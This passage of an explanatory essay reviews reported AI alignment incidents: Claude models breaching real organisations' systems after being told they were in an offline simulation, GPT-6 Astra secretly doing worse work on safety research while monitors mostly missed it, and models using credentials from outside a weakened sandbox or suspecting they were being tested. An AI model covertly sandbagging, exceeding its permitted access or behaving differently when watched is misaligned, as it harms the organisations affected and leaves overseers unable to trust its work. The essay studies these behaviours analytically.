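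Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents for which a false belief is a more plausible explanation. The prompts told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A model that would never knowingly attack anyone could do this if it believed the prompt. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, though the search did not cover the AISI incident, which was as serious. This result gives little idea of how often models would misbehave if they had the chance, because a serious incident can happen only when a model can reach real systems.

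### Doing worse on purpose

A habit of chasing scores can't easily explain behavior that lowers a model's score. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as improving AI capabilities. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

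The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. Its monitors mostly failed to detect the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Search over outcomes could produce this result if the model predicted that the research would do harm and tried to prevent it. Secretly doing poor work might be more effective than refusing, since staff could give a refused job to another model. But training a model to avoid harmful requests could also make it reluctant, so that it does worse work whenever a task sounds dubious, without predicting any outcome. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that another team had already finished the same research. Sabotage would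 then achieve nothing, so a model trying to prevent the research should work normally, while one with a general reluctance should still do badly.

Astra's behaviour shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always push a model toward the highest score on its current task, and that an apparently ethical motive can make a model less honest.

### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

Models' conduct can change quickly from one version to the next. Anthropic placed several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

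Yudkowsky argued that the ability to solve hard problems and the tendency to force a way past obstacles are the same thing. Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, yet it went outside the sandbox about a twelfth as often, so the ability and the tendency did not increase together, at least on this measure. That is easier to explain if going outside the sandbox was largely a trained habit, or if the model still searches for ways to finish its task but now rules out some of them.

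The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 also suggested more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a separate UK government test in which a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In AISI's replay, newer Claude models likewise attacked less than Mythos 5 and more often stated that they were being tested. When a model suspects a test, staying inside the sandbox is weak evidence that it respects limits, since a model aiming for its grader's approval would also stay inside.
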